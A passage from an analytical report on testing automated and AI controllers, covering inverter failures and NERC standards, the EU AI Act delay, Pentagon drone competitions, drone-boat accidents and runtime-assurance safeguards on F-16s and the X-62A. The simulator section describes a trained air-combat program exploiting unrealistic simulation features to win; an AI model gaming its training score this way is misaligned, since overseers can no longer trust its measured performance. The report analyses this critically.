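NERC concluded that studies should have caught every one of these problems before the plants were connected. Grid planners' usual simulations of new plants leave out the fast changes in the waveform that set off the inverters' protection. *Electromagnetic transient* simulations include these changes, but few planners ran them, and developers often failed to supply the accurate equipment models that these simulations need. Once everyone had signed the connection agreement, the grid operator had little power to demand changes.

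Commissioning tests have a different weakness, because they don't include real faults on the grid. Engineers can check that a new plant starts, responds to commands and delivers power, but they won't short-circuit a 345,000-volt line to see how the plant reacts. Playing recorded faults into an inverter in a laboratory comes closer to testing that reaction.

Owners had to document that their protection settings lay outside a "no trip" zone of voltage and frequency, and auditors checked these documents rather than how the plants performed. Plants kept tripping inside the zone. Some owners had set their protection exactly on the edge of the zone because they thought the standard required it, and they could not tell investigators what equipment those settings protected.

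Learning from use went little better. Most owners did not know that their plants had behaved abnormally until somebody asked. Several replied that the plant had "operated as designed", and the vast majority planned no repairs. No rule required them to report such events, and they had little money at stake. A 100-megawatt plant that shuts down for five minutes loses about 8 megawatt-hours, or $250 of sales at $30 per megawatt-hour, while the risk of a blackout falls on everyone connected to the grid. One manufacturer had stopped shipping inverters with the function that caused the largest loss of generation, but it removed the function from existing plants only if their owners asked.

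### From guidelines to enforceable standards

In October 2023 FERC issued Order 901, directing NERC to write binding standards for inverters and noting that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016. FERC approved the main result, a ride-through standard called PRC-029-1, in July 2025 (*Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through*, 2025). The standard makes owners responsible for what the plant actually does. Within set limits, a plant must stay connected and keep operating through up to four voltage disturbances in ten seconds.

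Companion standards cover monitoring equipment and the investigation of unexpected losses. Steptoe's *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs* explains that these and the ride-through standard also apply to many smaller plants, and that the implementation dates all fall after 15 May 2026. In November 2025 NERC submitted five standards on sharing data and checking models, which FERC (2026) called the second tranche. FERC approved them on 19 February 2026, according to Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026). The last set concerns planning studies, and NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives a filing deadline of 4 November 2026.

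The industry votes on NERC's standards, and the ride-through draft failed three ballots. NERC then held a technical conference under a rule that lets its board intervene when voters reject a standard FERC has ordered. NERC had considered criteria stricter than the industry's voluntary standard, but dropped them after companies objected.

Owners of existing plants can seek an exemption if their hardware cannot comply, and the exemption lasts until they replace that hardware. The standard allows this because some equipment would be hard to upgrade. After the Blue Cut fire, at least one manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. Louisiana's utility regulator complained that the exemption favoured old plants at the expense of reliability.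 Ørsted, a Danish wind developer, thought the standard too strict because it might delay or stop projects and leave the grid short of power. FERC approved the standard but told NERC to consider relief for projects already under development, and to report later on how the exemptions had affected reliability.

FERC estimated that the paperwork would cost 1,372 owners a total of $5.5 million a year, or about $2,500 each for owners of the larger plants and $5,100 for the rest. The estimate leaves out new inverters, better simulations and lost sales, so the full cost to owners is unknown. Changing a time delay should cost little. Replacing a plant's inverters could be very expensive, but the exemption spares many existing plants from doing so.

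Nearly nine years passed between the fire and the approval of a ride-through standard, and developers kept building plants during that time. Texas had 7,200 MW of solar at the time of the first Odessa event. Less than four months later, it had 8,900 MW, with agreements signed for about 25,000 MW more. Any of those plants could be exempted from the standard if it has a limit that nobody can reprogram. One update can repair a whole fleet only if the manufacturer still exists, the hardware supports the update and the owner installs it.

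### What carries over to AI

Engineers wrote the inverters' rules, so investigators could trace the loss of 700 MW to one setting and reproduce the error by replaying the fault. A controller trained on data could be harder to repair, because it may have no single setting to find, and retraining it to correct one response can change others. But we can't estimate from these events how often trained controllers would fail, and one trained on thousands of recorded faults might do better than the hand-written rules did.

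Several of the causes have little to do with how the software was made, so they could also affect AI controllers. Identical controllers could all fail at once for the same reason, and two that work well separately could work badly together. A simulation could omit the part that fails, and certification could reward the wrong behaviour. Nobody can supervise a decision that takes 10 milliseconds, so people have to exercise any judgment beforehand, through the design and settings.

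In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment such as pumps and generators. The agencies advised operators to learn how AI fails, use it only where it has a clear advantage over simpler tools, test it before relying on it, keep people responsible for safety, and have a fallback in case the AI fails. They also wanted suppliers to disclose any AI built into their products and warned against leaving safety decisions to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

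This advice is sensible and would have helped with some of the problems at Odessa, but operators are free to ignore it. Most solar owners knew about NERC's guidelines but did not follow them.

### The EU AI Act and the postponement

The European Union set binding rules in its AI Act of 2024, which classes AI as "high-risk" if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, document the design, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The supplier must also build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system and stop it. Operators must assign trained staff to that oversight and monitor the system in use.

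For infrastructure, the Act relies on self-certification. Its introductory text also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would not apply to the inverters at Odessa. The text describes safety components as parts that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the system to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. An AI program that controlled a plant's ordinary output might therefore not count as a safety component, even if its failure could cause a blackout.

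These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards were late. The Act's requirements are general, and companies were relying on the standards to learn what "robust" means for a particular product. Without them, a small supplier might spend heavily on the wrong tests or withdraw a useful product, and national authorities might enforce the same words differently. The Blue Cut fire supports this argument, since manufacturers who misread an unclear standard built the mistake into their inverters.

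Opponents replied that the delay leaves the public without the protections for another 16 months, penalises companies that prepared on time and takes pressure off the people writing the standards. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless somebody later changes their design significantly. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply, much as the years of voluntary guidelines increased the number of solar plants that can now seek exemptions.

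The argument about standards is convincing for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, which are hard to test without an agreed method. It is weaker for logs and a way to stop the machine, which engineers know how to provide. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those two duties. At Odessa, the lack of recordings from individual inverters was one of the main obstacles to finding out what went wrong.

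### Attacks and near misses

Disturbance records are unusually good evidence of common-mode failure, because they come from instruments and cover many real machines at once. Three manufacturers made all the inverters involved in the solar losses of May 2021, and one manufacturer's inverters accounted for 63% of the lost output. Disturbances can also affect other kinds of machine, as when a power cut in San Francisco stalled driverless taxis.

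Near misses are much harder to see. The utility's system in 2016 took a reading about every four seconds, so an inverter could pause and recover between readings without the system recording it. In 2021 investigators examined only plants that had lost more than 10 MW. During the Blue Cut fire, 11 of the 15 line faults caused no recorded loss of solar power, although they were about as large and long as the other four. Some inverters may have come within a fraction of a hertz of tripping.

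The disturbances NERC describes began with accidents such as fires and failed equipment, which happen at arbitrary times. An intruder who gained control of many inverters could wait for the hour of highest solar output, or switch them off and on repeatedly. Even an accidental fault could be serious if it came at a bad time. After the Blue Cut fire, NERC's task force simulated faults with solar supplying a large share of California's power. It found that one fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to voltages low enough to make them pause, six times what the grid lost on the morning of the fire.

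## Trials before purchase: drone competitions and military tests

Before an army buys a small attack drone, it can give the drone to soldiers, set up a dummy target in a field and count the hits. A solar plant's response to a short circuit on a live transmission line is harder to test, because nobody will cause one just to see how the plant reacts.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program uses competitions to decide which drones to buy. It has $1.1 billion to spend on *one-way attack drones*, which fly into a target and explode. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, West and Metz (2026), two of the officials in charge, told the Senate that they meant to buy more than 200,000 of these drones by January 2028 through four competitions called Gauntlets. The companies that score highest get the largest orders, so the programme combines market competition with pre-deployment testing.

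An operator normally steers these drones using video from their cameras, so the early rounds are better evidence about buying drones through competitions than about autonomy. Autonomy does count for more with each successive round.

### Gauntlet I

The first round ran at Fort Benning, Georgia, from mid-February to early March 2026. The Pentagon had invited 25 vendors, but its results list 26. Skycutter, a London company, may have joined late, since DroneXL noticed that it was missing from the original list.

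Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes a trial in which about 100 operators, mostly from the Army, the Marine Corps and special operations forces, had two hours' training on each system. They had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. Next they hunted for targets within about 5 kilometres in an urban setting, where the control link is harder to keep. The makers' own pilots could earn bonus points in an optional test with live warheads.

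Evaluators scored accuracy, set-up time and time to find the target. Operators said whether they would take the drone into battle. The programme also rated the company's ability to manufacture in quantity, and combined all of these into one score.

Skycutter won with 99.3 points. Its drone, developed with the Ukrainian company SkyFall, trails a fibre-optic cable about 20 kilometres long. The Californian start-up Neros came second with 87.5. Eleven companies won orders, and the last six finished within three points of one another, so their order probably means little. Several companies whose drones flew well won no orders, including Draganfly, Vector Defense and Ukraine's General Cherry, because the combined score also covered manufacturing and the operators' opinions. Those criteria are reasonable if the army needs thousands of drones by the summer, but they mean a high rank doesn't necessarily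 indicate a better weapon.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of the job. The operators flew by day against stationary targets, and nobody jammed their radio links. Jamming would not have affected Skycutter much, because its commands travel along a cable, but it could have changed the ranking of the radio-controlled drones below it.

The programme office acknowledged these limits. According to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*, officials described the ranking as "a snapshot of how the invited vendors performed against the mission vignettes", not a statement about the best drones in America. They also warned that a capable drone could score below a weaker one that was easier to fly. Because the soldiers had two hours' training, the contest partly measured how quickly they could learn the controls. An army that wants to give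 drones to ordinary infantry should care about that, but a specialist unit with months to practise might choose differently.

### Orders and deliveries

The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones from the 11 winners for about $150 million. The contracts required each company to deliver half its order within two and a half months and the rest 75 days later. The penalties for late delivery were lower payments or cancellation.

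By 25 August the programme's public tracker showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Metz had said earlier in the summer that the Pentagon had ordered 30,000, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Only three companies had finished their deliveries. Neros delivered its 2,400 drones first and received a bonus order for 2,000 more.

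A shortage of parts probably caused the delays. American law keeps the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukrainian and Russian factories rely on, and too few Western suppliers make substitutes. Officials had expected the orders to strain these suppliers and wanted to find the bottlenecks. Gauntlet I therefore worked as an experiment on industry, and it was more convincing than any paper assessment of factory capacity would have been.

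The drones delivered after the contest may differ from the ones the soldiers tested, however. Every drone delivered by three of the companies, including Skycutter, was still listed as "pending inspection" in August, which could mean trouble with components or just slow paperwork. A company that cannot get its usual motor or radio has a reason to substitute another, and if it does, the soldiers have not tested quite the same drone. The programme itself forced some redesigns by planning to refuse Chinese motors and batteries from the second round onwards. Inspectors can check that a replacement motor fits and runs, but somebody has to fly the new version to learn whether it performs as well as the old one.

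### Gauntlet II

The second round was harder to enter. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying trial at Camp Grayling, Michigan, according to UAS Vision's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. Nineteen companies went on to Fort Carson, Colorado, in August, each with 120 drones.

| | Gauntlet I | Gauntlet II |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' training | Two hours per system | Four days, as planned |
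| Long-range task | Up to 10 km | 15 km |
| Close-range task | Urban search within about 5 km | Confined spaces, within 2 km as planned |
| Night flying | None | Part of each run |
| Jamming | None | On separate lanes |
| Planned orders | 30,000 drones from 11 companies | About 60,000 drones from nine companies |

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* described plans for unscripted missions against moving and stationary targets up to 20 kilometres away, under continuous electronic warfare that could cut off command links and satellite navigation. According to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*, the long-range task was ultimately 15 kilometres, and the companies faced counter-drone systems on separate lanes. Separate lanes make it easier to tell why a drone failed, but they don't show whether it can fly 15 kilometres while resisting a jammer.

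In *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, Harper (2026) quotes officials as saying that 23 designs made 1,858 flights and that all 11 long-range designs reached 15 kilometres. In Gauntlet I, only 24% of drones had reached 10 kilometres.

Some of the improvement is surely real, because the makers had six months to fix what had gone wrong, but the comparison is poor. The 24% may refer to individual drones or to six designs out of 25. If it refers to individual drones, it cannot be compared with a count of designs, since a design might reach 15 kilometres once and fall short several times. The qualifying round had also removed the weakest entrants, and the operators were due to get days of training instead of hours. With changes to the drones, the operators' training and the selection all at once, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

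The evidence on jamming is weaker. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company that makes jammers, was one of three firms that played the enemy. LB.ua's *РЕБ української Phantom Defense випробували у США в межах програми Drone Dominance* (2026) reports that these trials lasted from 24 August to 2 September and involved 14 drone makers, five fewer than took part in the whole contest. Phantom Defense said it had jammed drones and intercepted their video.

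Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range category, claimed that its drones had proved reliable "under heavily contested conditions". It and Phantom Defense may both be right, if Phantom Defense jammed other companies' drones, but both have a commercial interest in their claims. 24 Канал's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США* pointed out that Phantom Defense had not given the number of drones it jammed, their models or its success rate. The Pentagon's announced results, which gave distances and rankings, don't settle the matter either, and it is unclear whether the jamming lanes counted towards the scores. A buyer outside the programme therefore cannot tell how well the winners resist jamming. Resistance to jamming was also the main thing left out of Gauntlet I.

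### Autonomy in the contest

The rules for Gauntlet II favoured drones that recognised targets automatically, searched an area by themselves or let one operator control several at once. Jamming makes these capabilities more useful, because a drone that can finish an attack alone doesn't need a radio link in the last few seconds.

The Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). The company won the close-quarters category with the Archer AI, which flies itself to a target that the operator has selected. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, a drone used this way counts as semi-autonomous and does not need senior review unless it also has an autonomous mode. The contest rewards steps towards drones that choose their own targets, and according to the programme's documents, the third and fourth rounds will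 involve more advanced autonomy.

Testers could use a contest to measure how often such a drone picks the wrong target, but only if the course includes things it shouldn't attack. The scoring criteria published for Gauntlet I covered accuracy, speed, ease of use and production. A drone that struck the right hulk quickly could have scored well on all of them, even if it would have attacked an ambulance parked nearby. Testers could park an ambulance near the hulk and deduct points from any drone that attacked the ambulance.

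The programme has been more specific about explosives. In a separate competition for warheads, held before purchase, it asked for three built-in safeguards: a visible indicator of whether the device was armed, a way to end the mission safely, and a timer to prevent detonation too close to the operator. The fuse requirements may be much more definite because engineers have decades of experience with fuses and much less with target-recognition software.

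### How fast the contests should go

Senator Jeanne Shaheen complained that six months between Gauntlets was too long, because Ukrainian makers had told her they revised their drones every two weeks. West and Metz say winning companies will also work with frontline testing units and revise their products weekly or monthly. This should fix common faults quickly, but the contest score applies only to the version the soldiers flew.

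The programme has meanwhile sped up. In November it held an extra round for reusable bomber drones, in which eight suppliers competed, six of them Ukrainian. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that an American entrant, Swarm Defense, developed its prototype in two and a half weeks. A drone developed that quickly can have almost no operating history before the soldiers see it. The next competition, for longer-range strike drones and worth up to $500 million, allows more time. Defense Daily's *DIU Adds $500 Million Extended Range Strike Challenge To Drone Dominance Gauntlet* dates the demonstration to March 2027, with a further trial by the eventual users in June.

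### Drone boats and strike drones that failed

Navy tests of larger autonomous machines went less smoothly. In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California, and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. Reuters reported the collision from videos it had obtained. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says the stalled boat was adrift when the other approached from its right at high speed. The moving boat shot over the stalled boat's deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had made the boats.

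A few weeks earlier, a support boat had capsized in a separate Navy test and thrown its captain into the sea. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025), a brief second-hand account, attributes the capsize to a sudden acceleration during a tow. It attributes both accidents to software faults and human error, including a loss of communication between the systems on board and separate autonomy software. If so, each program might have passed a test on its own, and the problem was in the connection between them.

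In the autumn, the Financial Times reported that strike drones from Stark, a German start-up, had missed their targets in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces that year. Stark replied that crashes are a normal part of developing a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson similarly described the boat tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", The Independent reported.

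This defence is mostly right. A trial in which nothing ever goes wrong is probably too easy, and a company punished for every crash will learn to arrange easy trials. The July collision damaged some equipment, and the engineers may have learned a good deal from a fault that could have killed people in a busy harbour.

But this defence of failing in trials works only if the buyer waits for the lesson. Procurement records showed that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. Buying early may have been a sensible gamble because software is easy to change after delivery, but a fault in the hull or the wiring between two makers' systems would be more expensive to fix across a fleet. The public also learned of the collision from leaked videos, and other makers can hardly learn from an accident they never hear about. Trials can also endanger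 people nearby, as they did the captain who ended up in the water.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

Simulation appears to let testers see a weapon fail without physical damage. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's main sponsor of experimental technology, used it to test a computer program for air combat, which comfortably beat a human pilot. DARPA then put the program into a real aircraft with an experienced test pilot on board, who could switch it off and take over.

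Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that pilots testing an AI system kept switching it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation made the pilots end the test.

If a simulation does not penalise near misses, a program trained to maximise its score may learn to win by flying very close. The simulated aircraft may also respond more predictably than a real one, or its sensor data may be less noisy. Training makes these gaps worse, because the program will tend to exploit any feature of the simulation that helps it win, including the unrealistic ones. Its score can then rise without any improvement in how it performs in a real aircraft.

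The pilots' reaction doesn't prove that the manoeuvres were dangerous. Some may have been sound tactics that alarmed the pilots but that an uncrewed aircraft could perhaps use. By taking over, the pilots also prevented anyone from seeing what would have happened next, much as a car's safety monitor does when it brakes before a possible crash. The test did show that the simulation had left out something the users cared about. Wallin concluded that developers should bring in operators long before the operational test, and the Gauntlets are a good model for this.

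Simulation is still a cheap way to reject bad designs. Before using the results as evidence of safety, an assessor should compare them with some real flights that cover the situations that matter, because a simulator that predicts level flight perfectly may be badly wrong about a dogfight.

At the same event, retired General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said military testers are used to software that changes every couple of years, but AI may need updates within hours or days during a war. He suggested training people in combat units to test the updates, since a central test facility would be too slow. He also thought it risky to rush systems into the field for fear of China, because the enemy would try to counter them and their faults would then appear in battle.

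### Rare faults, storage and friendly forces

Contests are a good way to measure average performance on tasks chosen in advance. If one drone hits eight targets out of ten and another hits three, a few dozen flights will usually show which is more accurate. Because soldiers fly the drones, a manufacturer cannot use its own expert pilots to hide a clumsy control panel. The public ranking also makes it harder for officials to favour a familiar supplier.

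Detecting rare faults would take far more flights than the 1,858 in Gauntlet II, which averaged about 81 per design. Even if a design had flown all 81 without attacking its own side, the formula given earlier would rule out only failure rates worse than about 1 in 27. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the contest would have a 92% chance of missing the fault, and an order of 14,000 drones, each used once, would produce about 14 such attacks.

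A contest also lasts only a few weeks. One-way drones don't wear out in service, but they may spend years in a warehouse, and testing a new drone cannot show how its battery will perform after three winters. Boats and reusable bombers also have to survive salt, vibration and hurried repairs. The army could learn about some of this by flying a random sample of its stored drones each year.

The hardest condition to reproduce in a trial is the presence of other systems around the weapon. In a war, drones from nine makers may share the sky and the radio spectrum with friendly jammers, helicopters and air defences. Wallin worries about how autonomous systems will interact once people are less involved, and he doubts that anybody can test every combination. The Patriot battery that killed Lieutenant White fired because nearby radars had interfered with one another, a fault that a trial of one battery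 on an empty range would not have revealed.

Large exercises can cover some of these combinations, but they are expensive, and an office in a hurry to buy may not want to wait for one. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps run the Gauntlets, must also get drones to the troops quickly, and its director now co-leads Project Agincourt. He has good reason to want a demanding contest, since bad drones would embarrass him, but less reason to add tests that could delay an order of 60,000 because of a fault that no competitor has yet shown.

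## Engineering demonstrations: safeguards built into the machine

A drone maker that cannot find every rare fault before delivery can still limit the damage those faults do. If thoroughly checked software stops a drone at the edge of its assigned area, a targeting error cannot destroy a truck in the next town. Engineers have flown safeguards like this on fighter jets with encouraging results, though mostly against dangers that a simple program can detect from measurements such as height and distance.

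### How runtime assurance works

Most runtime assurance follows a design called *Simplex*, which engineers first proposed for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it only has to keep the machine out of danger.
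- The monitor watches the machine and decides which controller is in charge.

The backup can be much less capable than the complex controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. A drone's backup might only brake and hover. The Boeing 777's backup is more capable. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the aircraft's main controller runs beside a second controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

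Engineers have to design the switching rule for each machine. Suppose that a drone must not cross a boundary and that its backup brakes in a straight line. If the drone approaches at speed *v*, takes *t* seconds to react and brakes at *a* metres per second squared, the room it needs to stop is:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A drone that flies at 20 metres a second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared will travel 10 metres before it starts braking and another 50 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup about 60 metres before the boundary, regardless of the complex controller's commands.

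| Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 70 m |
| 40 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 220 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 110 m |

These figures leave no margin for error. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel 2 metres between checks. Satellite navigation may also be wrong by 5 metres, so the monitor should switch at 67 metres rather than 60. The guarantee also depends on the engineers describing the drone correctly. If a tailwind halves the braking and the monitor still uses the old figure, it will switch at 60 metres and the drone will stop 50 metres past the boundary.

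The engineers must also decide when the complex controller gets control back. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), in the traditional design it never does. That is safe, but one strong gust could end a mission. If the monitor returned control as soon as the drone stopped, though, the complex controller might fly straight at the boundary again. A better rule might have the backup fly the drone 100 metres back inside first, and have the monitor return control only if the complex controller's next command would still leave room to stop. Phan and colleagues propose switching back in this way and also retraining the complex controller, so that the backup has to take over less often.

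Engineers disagree about which parts they need to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that checks the monitor, the backup and the switching logic to a high standard, so the complex controller can remain unverified. The other school does not assume that the backup is safe. Its software calculates where the backup would take the machine from each new position, and if the new path is unsafe, the machine follows the last safe one. This saves work on the backup but relies heavily on the prediction.

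The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in September 2025, though the Pentagon's developmental testers had hoped to publish it in 2024. It recommends runtime assurance partly because the technique lets testers try riskier manoeuvres. It also lists drawbacks, including more complexity, more computing and more software to verify. The department warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define. The drone's boundary depends on distance, speed and braking, but a fighter's can also depend on height, attitude, airspeed and the load on its wings.

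### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-documented safeguard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force and NASA developed it to prevent crashes in which pilots fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a tight turn, lose their sense of direction or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system predicts collisions by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

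In January 2020 an F-16 pilot fainted at 15,800 feet over Nevada, and Auto GCAS took over about 2,600 feet above the ground. That July, another pilot fainted over Nevada at 17,000 feet, and the system took over at about 4,000 feet. The height at which it takes over depends on speed and flight path. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reported that the Air Force Safety Center concluded they would have acted too late on their own.

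Lockheed credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Its page is undated, but the count must be more recent than the one a company spokesperson gave Popular Science in 2021, which was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also counts three F-22s. Lockheed has an interest in reporting a high number, but these saves are easier to confirm than most avoided accidents, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has few other ways to survive.

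The Air Force tested Auto GCAS for 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before fitting it to the fleet, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Testers could run so many trials because they could point an aircraft at the ground on demand. Even if every recovery had worked, the tests would have ruled out only failure rates worse than about 1 in 530. That is good enough for a last resort, since a system that failed once in 530 emergencies would still prevent nearly all of these crashes.

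Unnecessary pull-ups, or *nuisance activations*, have to be much rarer, because the system runs throughout every flight. According to Lockheed's page, more than 600 F-16s have it. If each flew 200 hours a year, one unnecessary pull-up per 1,000 hours would mean 120 a year, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off. One of the design rules in Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* is therefore that Auto GCAS should activate only when it has to. Test pilots trusted the system partly because it seldom interfered and because its pull-up resembled their own. Lockheed publishes no count of nuisance activations alongside its count of saves, so outsiders cannot tell how many the Air Force has accepted for each pilot saved.

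Taiwan's experience supports the Pentagon leadership's argument that delay is dangerous too. Its air force asked for Auto GCAS after a fatal F-16 crash in 2018, but no version existed for its jets' older, analogue flight controls. Two more pilots died in 2020 and 2022 after fainting, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), and in January 2026 another F-16 crashed into the sea. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reported that Taiwan's version was still in testing in October.

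Much of this delay came from adapting the system to the analogue controls. Skipping the tests could have endangered the pilots the system was meant to protect, because the software can take over the controls. It is also uncertain whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the January crash. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system gets its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails.

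### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. In late 2022 the school and DARPA installed learned controllers in it, of the kind that had beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights. They kept the aircraft's existing protection system, which dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* reports that the teams also had rules for stopping a dogfight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

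In less than a year the teams made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, describes mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the controller off during the dogfights. This seems to conflict with Wallin's account of pilots repeatedly switching it off, but he may have been describing other flights. Kohler does not report how often the automatic safeguards tripped, which would be better evidence of how safely the controllers flew.

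The Air Force classified the outcomes of the dogfights, so outsiders cannot judge how well the controllers fought. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the earlier simulations had no rule against exceeding the F-16's structural limits. The developers added such rules shortly before the live flights. A safety trip helps guard against such omissions because it does not depend on what the controller learned in training.

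The trips also make rapid revision safer. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they let engineers update a controller after a flight and fly the new version within hours without raising new airworthiness problems. This pace of revision is close to what the Pentagon's leadership wants, but it is safe because engineers proved the protective part of the aircraft long before anyone installed AI.

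Lockheed and the school used the same approach in the autumn of 2025 to test controllers that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that they tested at least five controllers in about half a dozen live flights, with two people aboard each time. Lockheed counted more than 100 test points, and The Aviationist (2026) reports that the company's engineers corrected the code and reloaded it within hours.

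In April 2026 a controller used a live infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, a figure it attributes to Lockheed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* gives the same total but not the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also installed an outside developer's controller and tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous software within limits set by the user.

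A safety trip usually ends the manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual safeguard on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft started a level 180-degree turn at that moment, and calculates how close the turn would bring it to any limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

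command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

When the aircraft has plenty of room, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. *λ* rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control, and falls again as the aircraft turns away. Control therefore returns to the pilot without a separate switching rule.

A human pilot tried to break the limits over five flights and 14 test points. The software kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and inside its geographic boundary. The aircraft exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because the software used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. The overshoots were harmless, and an extra margin would probably have prevented them, but they show how a guarantee proved for a model can fail on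 a real aircraft.

Singletary runs a company that sells such technology. His tests also had a person at the controls, and a learned controller might push against the limits in ways no pilot would. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network under a similar safeguard, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) outlines how a live test might work. Testers would fly only in clear weather, stay high enough to avoid the ground, keep a safety pilot ready and also try the safeguard with a scripted controller.

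### Limits on place and time, and refusing to act

Simpler safeguards can help even without a full backup controller. A geographic limit, or *geofence*, keeps a machine inside a permitted area, but only while its position estimate is accurate. A drone that loses satellite navigation may drift across the boundary while its estimate still puts it inside. A time limit needs only a clock, which an enemy cannot jam from a distance, but the right limit for a mission is a guess.

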